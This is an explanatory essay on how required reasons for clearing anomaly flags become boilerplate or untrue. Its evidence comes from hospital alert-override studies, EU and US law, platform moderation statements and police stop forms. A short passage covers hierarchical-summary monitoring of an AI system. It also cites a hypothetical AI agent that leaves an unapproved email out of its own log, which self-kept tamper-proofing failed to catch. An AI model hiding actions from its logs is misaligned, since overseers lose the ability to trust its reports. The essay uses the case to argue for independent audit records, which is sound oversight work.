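# Boilerplate reasons for clearing anomalies: how a required justification becomes a formality, and how to check it

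## The rule that an anomaly may be cleared only with a recorded reason

Layered review is a way of reading a body of evidence too large for any one reader. Reviewers, who may be people or computer programs, summarise the original documents. Other reviewers condense those summaries, and the process repeats until the person making the decision receives a page or two. Each stage is a layer. Condensing tends to lose rare items, so a common safeguard is to mark anything anomalous and carry the mark to the top unless a reviewer records a reason for removing it. A reviewer can satisfy that rule with a stock phrase, a restatement of the decision or something untrue, and the file will still look complete. Organisations try to prevent this by requiring facts of the case in every reason, by checking a sample of past decisions, or by having a second person decide the same matter from scratch.

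Suppose a pipeline operator wants to know whether its emergency shut-off valves close within the five seconds its safety rules allow. It has 10,001 maintenance logs, each from one test of one valve. In 10,000 of them the valve closed in time, but in the other a technician wrote that valve 4417 took 40 seconds. First-layer reviewers each summarise about a hundred logs, a second layer condenses the hundred or so summaries into ten, and the head of safety gets one page of 500 words, or about one word for every 20 logs. "The valves close within the permitted time" is a fair summary of the logs, but it leaves out the one that the head of safety most needs to see.

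People who build summarising software describe the same loss. *ReadingMachine* (2026), which presents a method for reading large collections of text by computer, notes a known fault of summarising summaries, which is that the process often drops minority or infrequent claims and smooths over disagreements. Li (2026), in *Discovery-Oriented Faceting*, argues that this happens because summarising tools aim to cover the main themes, which pushes edge cases out of view. When Li ranked categories of documents by distinctiveness instead of size, quite different material came to the top in all four domains tested.

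The anomaly therefore has to travel separately from the summary. A flag marks an item of evidence that looks anomalous and needs a decision. Each layer passes the flag up beside the summary, no matter how many ordinary logs surround it, until some layer clears it by deciding that it needs no further attention. Clearing has to be possible, because a top reader who received every flag would again have too much to read. For a sense of scale, The Next Web (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that a two-stage search by the AI company Anthropic marked 9.2 million transcripts for closer review.

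Passing a harmless flag upward takes somebody only a few minutes, but clearing a real anomaly at any layer hides it from everyone above. If three layers in turn each wrongly clear one real anomaly in ten, independently of one another, only about 73 in 100 reach the top. The rule therefore requires a recorded reason only for clearing an anomaly, not for passing it upward.

Layered summaries are already used to oversee AI systems. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic watches for misuse of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. A language model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries, usually for one user at a time. It sorts the result into tiers of harm and cites example interactions that human reviewers can open. Staff compared first-layer summaries with the originals and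 judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding about harm. The quality of the second-layer summaries was harder to measure, and Anthropic presented the system as early research.

### What the reason is for

Requiring reviewers to explain why an anomaly, such as a slow valve, does not matter is meant to make them open the log before clearing it. A later reader can then check the explanation against the evidence. If a valve of that type fails two years later, investigators can find out who cleared the anomaly and what reason they gave.

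Legal scholars have thought about these purposes for longer than designers of review systems have. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, survey what the giving of reasons does in law. In their account it makes officials decide more slowly and with more care, and the effect starts before anyone asks to see the reasons, because people drift towards decisions that they could defend. It lets the person affected prepare a rebuttal and estimate the chances of an appeal. It also preserves a record for whoever reviews the decision later. (Jurors, who give no reasons, are the familiar exception. There the law relies on deliberation among them to restrain their judgment.)

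Another function on their list is to make decisions easier to accept, which adds to the authority of whoever decides. Reasons can do this whether or not they would survive a test. Wasserman Rozen and her co-authors argue that the gain in care depends on a human decision-maker with a reputation to lose, so an explanation that a machine generates for its users mostly fails to provide that gain but is still very good at winning acceptance. This is an argument from legal theory, with no measurements behind it, and it concerns explanations given to members of the public rather than a reviewer's note to the next layer. The argument is also harder to apply to a language model that writes its reason before it decides, since the text can then influence the decision. Still, anyone who puts an AI reviewer under the flag rule should not assume that having to write a reason makes it examine the log more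 carefully.

### The same duty in law

In the United States, a court that reviews a federal agency's action considers only "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action". The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), which concerned the government's attempt to end DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. The department's acting secretary ended the programme in 2017, giving as her only reason that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found fault with her explanation, her successor added policy reasons, which the Supreme Court refused to consider. An agency may elaborate on its original reason or make a new decision with new reasons, but it may not attach new reasons to the old decision.

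The government argued that a fresh decision would be "an idle and useless formality". The Court conceded that procedural requirements can often seem so, but defended this one because it keeps agencies accountable, gives some assurance that their reasons are more than convenient positions for a lawsuit, and spares the other side from having to answer reasons that keep changing. Much of this also applies to cleared flags. A reason that the reviewer writes only when an auditor asks for it is poor evidence of why the reviewer cleared the flag.

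The comparison is imperfect because the department was giving reasons for taking an action, whereas a reviewer who clears a flag declines to take one. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 precedent that the Court discussed in the DACA case, US courts generally leave decisions not to enforce to the agency, partly because a refusal gives a court no action to review. The US rule on contemporaneous reasons therefore supports the flag rule only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest when a reviewer clears a flag.

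European Union law comes closer. *Article 296* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. *Right to good administration* (2016), Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), the European Court of Justice explained what such a duty requires when an authority dismisses a concern. Complainants had alleged that France was giving unlawful state aid to a company called Sécuripost, including a loan of 15 million francs. The European Commission investigated and found no aid. The Court held that the Commission had to give the complainants at least an adequate explanation of why the facts and legal points in their complaint failed to show any aid, though it could pass over points that were plainly irrelevant or of minor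 importance.

A reviewer who clears a flag is in nearly the same position, and may also ignore trivia. But the complainants against Sécuripost had a strong motive to read the Commission's reasons closely, and they could go to court over them. Valve 4417 has no complainant, except perhaps the technician who timed it, so probably nobody will read the reason unless the organisation arranges for somebody to do it.

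The judges in *Sytraval* also distinguished the objection that the reasons are inadequate from the objection that the decision is wrong in substance. A litigant can raise either one alone. If the reasons are inadequate, the court must raise the issue even if no party does.

### Four properties of a recorded reason

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, builds on that distinction and divides the question "is this a good record of a decision?" into four, each about one property of the record. Brandes argues for the scheme from law and earlier work on record-keeping, but did not study whether readers do better with records that satisfy it. The scheme is still worth adopting because each property needs a different kind of checker, and people who say that a reason is "fine" have often checked only the property that is easiest to check.

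*Conformance* means that the record's required fields are present, filled in, and consistent with one another. A record does not conform if, for example, its evidence is dated after the decision that supposedly rests on it. A program can check all this without understanding the content.

*Adequacy* means that the content is specific enough to use. According to Brandes, a reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see how far it reaches, work through it again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. Adequacy requires most of conformance, since a missing answer is useless, but a record can conform fully and still be inadequate. A field can be filled with a stock phrase instead of a fact, and someone has to read the entry to tell which it contains.

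*Fidelity* means that the record is true, both about the facts and about how the decision was made. In a faithful record, the reviewer looked at the listed evidence and decided for the stated reason at the stated time. To confirm this, a checker needs something outside the record, either the cited items themselves or a second record kept outside the reviewer's control.

*Merits* concern whether the decision was right. To check them, someone has to go back to the evidence and decide the question again. Brandes leaves merits out of the definition of a sufficient record, reasoning that an adequate and true record of a wrong decision lets a later reviewer find the mistake.

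*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrow proof of the point about fidelity. It considers a firm which claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. In one possible history, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In another, it sends the same two and then a third without approval, and leaves the third out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so a checker who reads only the log must return the same verdict in both. Since "supported" would be false in the second history, the checker can only answer that the log does not settle the claim. A mail gateway controlled by another team would show the third email.

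Protecting the log against tampering does not solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues on a hash chain, a technique that makes later edits to a log detectable. When applied to the log that the agent's own software kept about itself, the chain caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. The theorem is about omitted actions, but Brandes extends the argument to untrue reasons by arguing that a procedure that reads only the record must treat a true record and a false record of the same form alike.

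### One log against ten thousand

In the earlier example of valve 4417 and its 40 seconds, a second-layer reviewer clears the flag and must record a reason. The reviewer might record any of the following five.

| Reason | What the reviewer wrote | Conformance | Adequacy | Fidelity | Merits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | (nothing) | Fails | Fails | Nothing to test | Depends on the valve |
| Circular | "Reviewed and cleared. No further action required." | Passes | Fails | True only if the reviewer did review the log | Depends on the valve |
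| Boilerplate | "Isolated reading, not representative of the wider data." | Passes | Fails | True of the logs; unknown as an account of the decision | Depends on the valve |
| Specific but false | "Timer T-88 failed its calibration check on 14 March. Retest on 15 March with a sound timer: closed in 4 seconds." (Neither event happened.) | Passes | Passes | Fails | Depends on the valve |
| Specific and true | The same words. (Both events happened.) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Very likely right |

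The blank, circular and boilerplate entries are all empty reasons because they give a reader nothing specific to the case with which to test the decision. A program that rejects empty fields will catch the blank entry, but one that only checks that the field is present will not, and a record format that Brandes tested had this flaw. The circular reason restates the decision or the reviewer's authority to make it. Its only factual claim is that a review took place, which the record cannot support.

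Boilerplate is harder to dismiss, because it sounds like an argument. In coding real records, Brandes treated a text as generic if it "would be equally true of any decision of the same type and ground". The sentence about an isolated reading is generic by this test, because it would read just as well in the next flagged log, where the problem might be a cracked seal. Also, this log was flagged because the reading was isolated, so the reviewer has given the cause of the flag as the reason for clearing it.

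The merits column barely varies because it rates the decision, and the reviewer made the same decision in every row. If valve 4417 does close in four seconds, clearing the flag was right even if the reason field was left blank. So a run of good outcomes is weak evidence that the reasons were good. Suppose that 99 of 100 flagged logs are harmless. A reviewer who clears them all with "isolated reading" will be right 99 times and will also clear the one real fault, and nobody reading the reasons afterwards will be able to tell which log it was.

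The true and false specific reasons look alike on the page. Both name a timer, two dates and a result, and both would satisfy a careful reader. To tell them apart, somebody has to check the workshop's calibration register and the retest log, and this check settles the matter only if the reviewer does not keep those documents. Unlike boilerplate, a specific reason gives the checker something to look up, so a missing entry in the register can expose a false one.

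A reviewer can give a true and specific reason for a wrong decision. Suppose the operator's rules accept a retest only if the pipe is at working pressure, and the reviewer had truthfully written that the workshop retested the valve on a bench with no pressure in it. The record passes on conformance, adequacy and fidelity, but the reviewer should not have cleared the flag. A colleague who knows the rule can see the mistake from the reason alone and reopen the flag.

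## What empty reasons look like and how common they are

Most counts of empty reasons come from hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the system may warn that the patient is allergic to it, already takes it, or takes another drug that interacts with it. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning, and many hospitals ask for a reason for an override. This is similar to clearing a flag, because someone has to explain why a warning doesn't matter. The main difference is that the doctor dismisses a warning about their own order, while the reviewer in the valve example dismisses a technician's finding.

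Two studies published the wording of the reasons as well as the counts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covered two hospitals in Riyadh, and *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covered ten sites in the United States. The empty reasons in these studies fall into roughly six kinds.

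| Kind | Real example | Study | What a reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank or nonsense | "Gjgfh" | Alsaidan and colleagues | Anything |
| Circular | "Physician Approved Override" | Alsaidan and colleagues | Why the physician approved it |
| Appeal to authority | "allowed by doctor" | Alsaidan and colleagues | Which doctor, and on what grounds |
| Stock weighing | "Potential benefit outweighs risk" | Wright and colleagues | Which benefit and which risk |
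| Promise of later action | "Will monitor patient for interaction" | Wright and colleagues | Which test, and when |
| Restated category | "Interaction noted" | Wright and colleagues | Why this interaction is acceptable |

Circular reasons and appeals to authority are easy to confuse. "Physician approved override" is circular when the physician who overrode the alert selects it, because it records only that the override happened. "Allowed by doctor" appeals to someone else's authority. That doctor may have had an excellent reason, but a later reader learns neither the reason nor the name. Some of the US sites let doctors choose "defer to pharmacist" for orders they had placed themselves. Wright and colleagues point out that the software did not necessarily pass the question to the pharmacist.

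Stock weighing, promises and restated categories are all boilerplate, but a few more words could turn any of them into a proper reason. "Will monitor" is empty, but a plan to test a patient's blood clotting on Tuesday and Friday would give a colleague something to judge. Some of the US menus did name a precaution, such as heart monitoring. Promises also differ from the other kinds because somebody can check the patient's chart and may find that the monitoring was never done.

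### Four million overrides in Riyadh

Alsaidan and colleagues collected every drug alert from June 2015 to December 2017 at the two hospitals of King Saud University Medical City, which have a total of 1,100 beds. The system produced 4,446,730 alerts, and doctors overrode 4,231,743 of them, or 95.2%. To override an alert, a doctor had to pick an entry from a menu, and a free-text box then appeared.

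The most common choice was "physician approved override", at 43.4% of overrides, followed by "no overridden reason selected", at 37.7%. The second was an option on the menu, so doctors could meet the requirement to choose a reason without giving one. Other choices were "physician reviewed drug interaction" (7.8%), "physician clinical judgement" (5.5%) and "physician addressed" (3.0%). No option on the menu named a fact about a patient, such as a test result or an earlier course of the same drug.

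A doctor with a good reason could therefore record it only as free text. Doctors typed something in 13,461 cases, or 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as a single letter or "CCCC". That leaves about 4,300 readable entries, or roughly one for every thousand overrides, and some of these were just appeals to authority ("DR DECISOON"). In one of the few informative entries, the doctor explained that a patient was struggling with refills due on different days and so had received all the prescriptions at once. A pharmacist could have checked that against the dispensing dates.

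Some of the menu choices did not fit the alert. Doctors and pharmacists recorded that they had reviewed a drug interaction 331,667 times, but they overrode only 310,096 drug-interaction alerts, so at least 21,000 of these entries must have been for other kinds of alerts.

Most of the decisions were sound despite the bad reasons. Two clinical pharmacists checked 307 overrides against the patients' records and judged 244 (79%) appropriate. Many of the alerts were trivial. About 80% of all alerts warned of a duplicate drug, and a doctor could trigger several of these by making up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from tablets of different strengths.

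The 79% is only a rough estimate for all overrides. The pharmacists reviewed similar numbers of most alert types, so duplicate-drug alerts made up only 37 of the 307 cases reviewed, though they accounted for about four-fifths of all overrides. Weighting each type by its actual frequency raises the figure to about 87%, but that estimate depends mostly on those 37 cases. In an earlier pilot by the same team, which covered 92 randomly chosen alerts, the figure was only 59%. Most of the overrides seem to have been right, but the exact share is uncertain.

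The pharmacists approved a much smaller share of the allergy overrides. They approved 23 of 37 overrides of drug-allergy alerts, and only 16 of 37 where the system classed the alert as a "new" drug allergy. If the first rate held for all 11,122 overrides of drug-allergy alerts, about 4,200 were mistakes that could have exposed patients to reactions ranging from hives to anaphylactic shock. The recorded reasons would be almost no help in finding them, because the menu offered the same phrases for a dangerous allergy as for a second strength of warfarin tablet.

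Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing the "no reason selected" entry and tailoring the rest of the menu to each type of alert. Removing only that entry would probably just move 1.6 million overrides from blank reasons to circular ones.

### Other hospitals

Riyadh's menu was unusually poor, but similar entries turn up elsewhere. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. "Physician aware" appeared among the reasons for overriding allergy alerts in six of them, and "provider approved" in another. Several studies also reported doctors who chose "other" and typed nothing. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overrides in primary care, doctors chose "other" 98 times but gave an explanation only 18 times. In six of those, they wrote that another healthcare provider had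 recommended the drug.

The largest American count is the one by Wright and colleagues, who gathered a year of drug-interaction alerts from ten sites. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 2.8 million alerts in 2016, or 91% of the total, and gave a coded reason for 2.0 million of those. The sites offered 177 different reasons between them. The researchers sorted these into 12 categories, and three categories accounted for 78% of the reasons given:

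- "will monitor or take precautions" (40%)
- "not clinically significant" (20%)
- "benefit outweighs risk" (18%)

The first of these is mostly a promise, and the last is mostly a stock weighing of risk against benefit. "Not clinically significant" is nearly circular, because overriding an alert as harmless already implies it. Reasons in the smaller categories were sometimes better. "Patient tolerated before", from a category that made up 6% of the total, is a stock phrase, but a pharmacist can check it against the patient's history.

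The 78% excludes overrides for which nobody chose a reason. Including them, about 85% of all overrides had either no coded reason or one from the three big categories. Some of the apparently blank overrides may have had typed explanations, which the researchers did not collect because such text often contained confidential patient details and sometimes passwords. One site, which required a reason for every override, supplied two-thirds of all the reasons in the study, so it heavily influences the pooled figures. At the eight sites where reasons were optional, prescribers gave one for 8% to 82% of overrides, depending on the site.

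Half of the 177 reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. Prescribers could dismiss an interaction warning with "Patient is NOT pregnant" or "Barrett's esophagus", and they chose such irrelevant reasons about 85,000 times. Many sites used one list for every type of drug alert, some because their software allowed nothing else. These reasons look specific and may well be true of the patient, but they do not address the warning. A reviewer who checks only whether a reason mentions a fact about the case would accept them.

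The mix of reasons doctors give depends a good deal on what the menu offers. Only five of the ten US sites had an entry in the "will monitor" category, yet it was the most popular category overall. Doctors in Riyadh never chose such an entry because their menu had none. At the hospital in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors promised monitoring in 33% of 6,551 overrides and a dose adjustment in another 27%, and gave no reason in 13%. These figures describe only what ended up in the record. A thoughtful doctor and a careless one may have clicked the same entry, so the differences don't show how carefully doctors think.

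A menu entry can also mean more to the person who chose it than to the next reader. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) note that pharmacists who review orders often find prescribers' reasons ambiguous.

### Twenty-five statements from online platforms

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons". It must also file a version without personal data in a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026. The database shows what organisations write when the law requires a specific reason for each of an enormous number of decisions, although these are reasons for acting rather than for clearing a flag.

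Brandes examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform. Brandes worked down a randomly ordered list of 396 platforms and took the first statement shown for 2 November 2026 from each platform that had one, until there were 25. Because of database errors, two of the statements came from later in the month. The platforms ranged from Reddit and Airbnb to national marketplaces and a news site.

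The database has a field for explaining why the content falls under the rule the platform invoked. Brandes had expected most platforms to use it properly, but in 18 of the 25 statements, neither that field nor any other free text explained why the item broke the rule. Fifteen of the 18 restated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule. The other three cited a narrower rule but did not identify what in the item broke it.

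Under a stricter reading, the count rises from 18 to 24. The six added statements gave short reasons such as "Photo Quality Issue" or said that a listing contained pre-owned products. They passed the original coding rule because they identify a feature of the item, but the stricter reading excludes them because they only state the conditions of a narrower rule. "Photo Quality Issue", for example, would apply equally well to any other blurry photograph. Only one statement passed under both readings. In it, the platform explained that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that the extension did not use.

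The stricter reading is probably too harsh on some of the six when the purpose is to check a decision. A user told that a picture carries another site's watermark can check by looking at it. "Photo Quality Issue" is more doubtful, since the user would have to guess what was wrong with the photograph.

One platform had entered "VIDE", the French word for "empty", in the required field for the facts it relied on. A program that rejects blank fields would accept this, just as the Riyadh system accepted "CCCC".

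The sample is much too small to describe the database. Even if it fairly represents the platforms that filed statements that day, 18 out of 25 is consistent with a true share between about half and nearly nine-tenths. Taking one statement from each platform also gives a small marketplace the same weight as a service that files millions. Larger studies that Brandes cites found that platforms differ greatly in what they submit, so the share of all 4.7 billion statements could be quite different.

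The coding is also open to question. Brandes wrote the rules before opening any statement but adopted the stricter reading after seeing 13 of them, and so treats 18 as the main result. One language model assigned the grades, a second reviewed them, and Brandes checked the outcome. No other person has repeated the coding. The statements users received may also have contained more than the public versions.

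Boilerplate can get into a format designed to prevent it. Brandes had earlier used a template to generate five example records, published to demonstrate a new format for recording decisions. The records covered matters as different as a disputed data label and the admission of a piece of software, but all five used identical text to explain how to challenge the decision.

### A circular template, phrase by phrase

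US judges have complained for years about one piece of boilerplate in decisions on disability benefits. If the Social Security Administration turns down an applicant, the applicant can ask an administrative law judge within the agency to hear the case again. Applicants often describe pain that no scan can confirm, and an administrative law judge who denies benefits has to explain why they discounted that testimony. This resembles clearing a flag, since the judge sets aside evidence that points to a different result. The applicant can then appeal to a federal court.

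Christine Bjornson appealed after a judge decided that she could work at a desk. She had apparently undergone nine operations on her brain and spine, and she testified to excruciating headaches four or five days a week. The judge's decision included a paragraph that the agency had drafted to insert in any decision where it applied. Judge Posner (2012), in *Christine Bjornson v. Michael Astrue*, examined that paragraph, which has four parts, for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago.

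The paragraph opens with "After careful consideration of the evidence", but nothing else in it helps anyone check whether the judge considered the evidence carefully.

In the first step of the agency's two-step test for symptoms such as pain, the judge then accepts that the applicant's impairments "would reasonably be expected to cause the alleged symptoms". The wording doesn't mention a specific impairment or symptom, so the same sentence could be used for a back problem or a heart problem.

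The next phrase, "the claimant's statements concerning the intensity, persistence and limiting effects of these symptoms", refers to the evidence that the judge is about to reject. Bjornson had made many such statements, including that the headaches made her vomit when she stood up, that her painkillers sent her back to bed for hours, and that she spent most of the day lying down. A judge could believe some of these and doubt others, but the paragraph doesn't distinguish between them.

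The paragraph ends by finding that her statements "are not credible to the extent they are inconsistent with" the judge's assessment of her "residual functional capacity", the agency's term for ability to work. Posner wrote that this "gets things backwards". The judge had to decide whether to believe her about the headaches before assessing her ability to work, but the paragraph uses that assessment as the reason to reject the evidence against it.

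The phrase "to the extent" makes matters worse because it leaves the extent unspecified. The sentence would fit a judge who disbelieved everything Bjornson said or one who doubted a single detail. An expert on the job market had testified that there would be no jobs for her if she had to lie down for at least an hour of the working day at unpredictable times. Her case therefore depended on whether the judge believed that she had to lie down, and nobody could tell that from the paragraph.

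An earlier version ended with the finding that the applicant's statements were "not entirely credible". The Seventh Circuit called it "meaningless boilerplate" in 2010, and Posner thought the longer version was "even worse". The government defended the paragraph as an indispensable aid to overworked judges, but its lawyer admitted, when the court asked, that he did not know what the paragraph meant.

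Under *SSR 96-7p*, a 1996 Social Security Administration ruling, a single conclusory statement about credibility was not sufficient, and judges had to give specific reasons supported by the evidence. While this ruling was in effect, the agency supplied its judges with a stock paragraph that did not meet the requirement.

In March 2016 the Social Security Administration replaced that ruling with *SSR 16-3p* (2016), which dropped the word "credibility" and explained that judges should evaluate symptoms, not an applicant's character. The agency attributed the change to its own experience and to a study by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. It did not mention the courts' complaints. The new ruling repeated the ban on conclusory statements in nearly the same words. Posner (2016), in *Mikeal Cole, Jr. v. Carolyn Colvin*, expected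 little practical difference, saying that judges would "obviously" go on assessing whether applicants' accounts of pain were credible.

The stock paragraph changed as well. In a version that came before a federal court in Chicago in 2018, the judge wrote that the applicant's statements "are not entirely consistent with the medical evidence and other evidence in the record". This is an improvement, at least on paper, because the judge now compares the testimony with the evidence instead of with the conclusion, and refers the reader to reasons given elsewhere in the decision. The paragraph still does not identify which statements the judge rejected or which evidence contradicts them.

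Whether a paragraph like this is an empty reason depends on what comes after it. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2014), the Seventh Circuit criticises the wording when the judge offers no further explanation. When the judge goes on to discuss the applicant's symptoms and the evidence about them, the court has treated the boilerplate as harmless. Searching decisions for the stock text would therefore overcount empty reasons. The court cases also don't show how common empty reasons are, because federal judges see only the denials that applicants challenge.

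In *Minger v. Berryhill* (2018), Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Cole refused to treat the newer wording as harmless. Under the agency's regulations, the test is whether an applicant's statements can "reasonably be accepted as consistent" with the evidence, but the stock paragraph required them to be "entirely consistent", a harder test. The hearing judge also gave reasons specific to Kelli Minger, including her work history and daily activities. Cole held that these reasons were not enough to uphold the decision, because the hearing judge might have applied the wrong test throughout.

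## Reasons that are specific but untrue

A reason can name a blood test, a street or a faulty timer and still be untrue. The false entry about valve 4417 cited a failed timer check that never happened. A reviewer might also write that the workshop will retest the valve on Friday, and then nobody does. Or the timer did fail, but the reviewer learned of it only after clearing the flag to finish the day's list, so the failure was not the reason for the decision. All three entries would pass as adequate but fail on fidelity. To find such failures, researchers have compared reasons with a second source, such as a patient's chart or a city's crime figures.

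### Promises to monitor a patient

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the study of 496 overrides in American primary care, checked whether prescribers had done what they promised. It covered 36 practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already shortened their software's list of interactions to reduce false alarms. Between 2009 and 2011, prescribers overrode 14,966 warnings about drug pairs likely to cause serious injury, or 60% of all the warnings. To override a warning, they had to pick one of five reasons, and the software let them order follow-up tests at the same time.

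The researchers drew eight overrides at random from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often, and judged 338 of the 496 (68%) appropriate. A pharmacist then checked whether the charts for those 338 supported the stated reasons. A physician independently read 80 of the same charts and mostly agreed. The pharmacist counted a promise to monitor as kept if somebody ordered the right test in time. The limit was three days for methotrexate, two weeks for the heart drug digoxin, and 12 weeks for a test of muscle damage.

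| Reason chosen | What the pharmacist looked for | Overrides checked | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | An order for the right test, in time | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | The recommended dose, or suitable monitoring if the warning gave no dose | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | Enough time on the newer drug (five half-lives) | 78 | 63 (81%) |
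| "Other", with nothing typed | A possible reason in the notes | 80 | 70 (88%) |
| All reasons, including rarer ones | As above | 338 | 214 (63%) |

Prescribers kept only 35.5% of their promises to monitor. In the other 78 cases, a colleague reading the record would have believed that somebody was watching for trouble, but the chart showed no test ordered in time. The claims that a patient had already tolerated both drugs held up much better. (The paper's abstract gives the impression that all 78 of those claims lacked support, but its results show that only 15 did.)

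The notes supported the overrides with blank reasons most often. Prescribers chose "other" and typed nothing for 80 overrides, yet the notes contained a possible justification for 70 of them, and in 47 cases somebody had prescribed the two drugs together before. The comparison slightly favors the blank entries, since a possible reason anywhere in the notes is easier to find than one particular test within a set number of days. Even so, an auditor who trusted the specific reasons and pulled only the charts with blank ones would have missed most of the promises that prescribers didn't keep.

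Some prescribers who broke the promise probably meant to order the test and forgot. The researchers suspect that others picked any entry that would get them past the screen, and the two cases look the same in a chart. Forgetting is a less convincing excuse here than elsewhere, because prescribers could order the test while making the promise. Among all 338 overrides, staff physicians did what they said they would in 67 of 143 cases (47%) and nurses in 49 of 59 (83%). This doesn't show that nurses are more truthful, because the two groups may have handled different drugs and given different reasons.

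The 35.5% probably doesn't describe the average prescriber, because the sample came from the people who overrode warnings most. Some patients may also have had tests outside the hospitals' network that the pharmacist could not see. On the other hand, the chart review left out promises attached to overrides the researchers had already judged inappropriate, and nobody knows how often prescribers kept those.

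### Whether an "inaccurate warning" was inaccurate

A doctor who overrides a warning as inaccurate is making a claim about the present, so somebody can check it the same day. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) tested such claims in six intensive care units at one American hospital. The researchers hoped the reason would identify bad warnings that the hospital could improve or turn off.

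Staff in the units overrode 26,501 warnings between June and November 2016 and gave "inaccurate warning" as the reason for 268 of them. Of these, 93 concerned allergies, doses or drug interactions, and two reviewers checked them against the patients' charts. They judged 61 of the 93 overrides (66%) appropriate, but the results differed sharply by type:

- allergy warnings: 40 of 48 appropriate
- dose warnings: 21 of 30 appropriate
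- interaction warnings: none of 15 appropriate

Many of the complaints about allergy warnings were fair. In one case, the software flagged an order for potassium in salt water because the patient had a recorded allergy to heparin, a blood thinner, and both entries listed salt water as an ingredient. In another, somebody had recorded a severe reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy, which set off a warning about the heart drug amiodarone.

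The interaction warnings were accurate. Most concerned drugs that can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm by lengthening the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat. The researchers suggest that doctors may have thought these warnings inaccurate because intensive care staff watch patients so closely. But close watching is a reason to go ahead despite an accurate warning, and the hospital's list of reasons included "will monitor". If the hospital had switched off the warnings that doctors called inaccurate, it would have lost 15 accurate ones. With so few cases, the true share of sound overrides could still be as high as about one in five, but even that would be too low to justify switching off the warnings.

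The reviewers judged whether each override was safe, not whether the warning was wrong. In 30 of the 40 appropriate allergy overrides, the patient had tolerated the drug before. The warning matched an entry in the patient's file, but the entry itself needed correcting. Staff corrected only one of the 48 entries during the patient's stay, so most of the same warnings could come back. "Patient tolerated before", which was also on the list, would have described the 30 cases more exactly than "inaccurate warning".

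Only 22 of the 493 people who overrode a warning ever used this reason, and the most frequent user chose it for just 39% of their overrides. The researchers take this as a sign that people chose it deliberately. If so, the doctors who dismissed those 15 interaction warnings may well have believed what they recorded. A policy against lying would not catch untrue reasons that reviewers write in good faith.

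### The "high-crime area" box

Police stop forms are a weaker comparison for cleared flags because they record reasons for taking an action. A false reason on a stop form makes a weak suspicion look stronger, whereas a false reason for clearing a flag hides a real problem. New York's forms are still worth examining because researchers could check the same stated fact against separate records for more than two million stops.

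American police may briefly stop a person if specific facts give them a reasonable suspicion of crime. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in a "high-crime area" can count towards that suspicion but is not enough alone. The Court did not explain how large the area may be, how recent the crimes must be, or which crimes count. Lower courts have mostly accepted an officer's word. Appeals judge Alex Kozinski complained that to his colleagues "it's a high crime area, because the officers say it's a high crime area".

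New York police officers had to fill in a form called the UF-250 after every stop. The police department added tick-boxes for the grounds of suspicion because of a lawsuit that sought to make officers document them. The form had about twenty boxes, including "suspicious bulge", "furtive movements", "time of day" and one for a high incidence of the reported offence. It also had a space for other grounds. The department did not order officers to write a narrative as well until 2013.

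*The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas* (Grunwald and Fagan, 2019) matched 2.46 million of these stops from 2007 to 2012 with nearby crimes that people had reported to the police. Officers ticked the high-crime box in 59% of stops, more often than any other box. They had at some time called almost every block in the city high-crime. In 98% of the city's small census areas, which average a twentieth of a square mile, they ticked the box in at least 30% of stops.

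Whether officers ticked the box had almost no connection with reported crime. Grunwald and Fagan tried different kinds of crime, periods from one month to two years, and areas from a few blocks to a whole police precinct, but even their best models explained only about 1% of the variation. The identity of the officer mattered far more. After allowing for the part of the city, about a quarter of officers ticked the box in roughly 25% of their stops, and another 40% ticked it in more than 75%. Adding the officer's identity to a model that already contained the suspect's characteristics, the neighbourhood's make-up and local crime raised the share of variation explained from about 2% to about 40%.

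Race also predicted whether officers ticked the box about as well as crime did, or better. With the officer held constant, the chance of a tick was 2.2 percentage points higher in the most violent small area of the city than in the least violent. It was also about 2.2 points higher for Black suspects than for white ones, and about 4.5 points higher in an area where all residents were Black than in one where none were.

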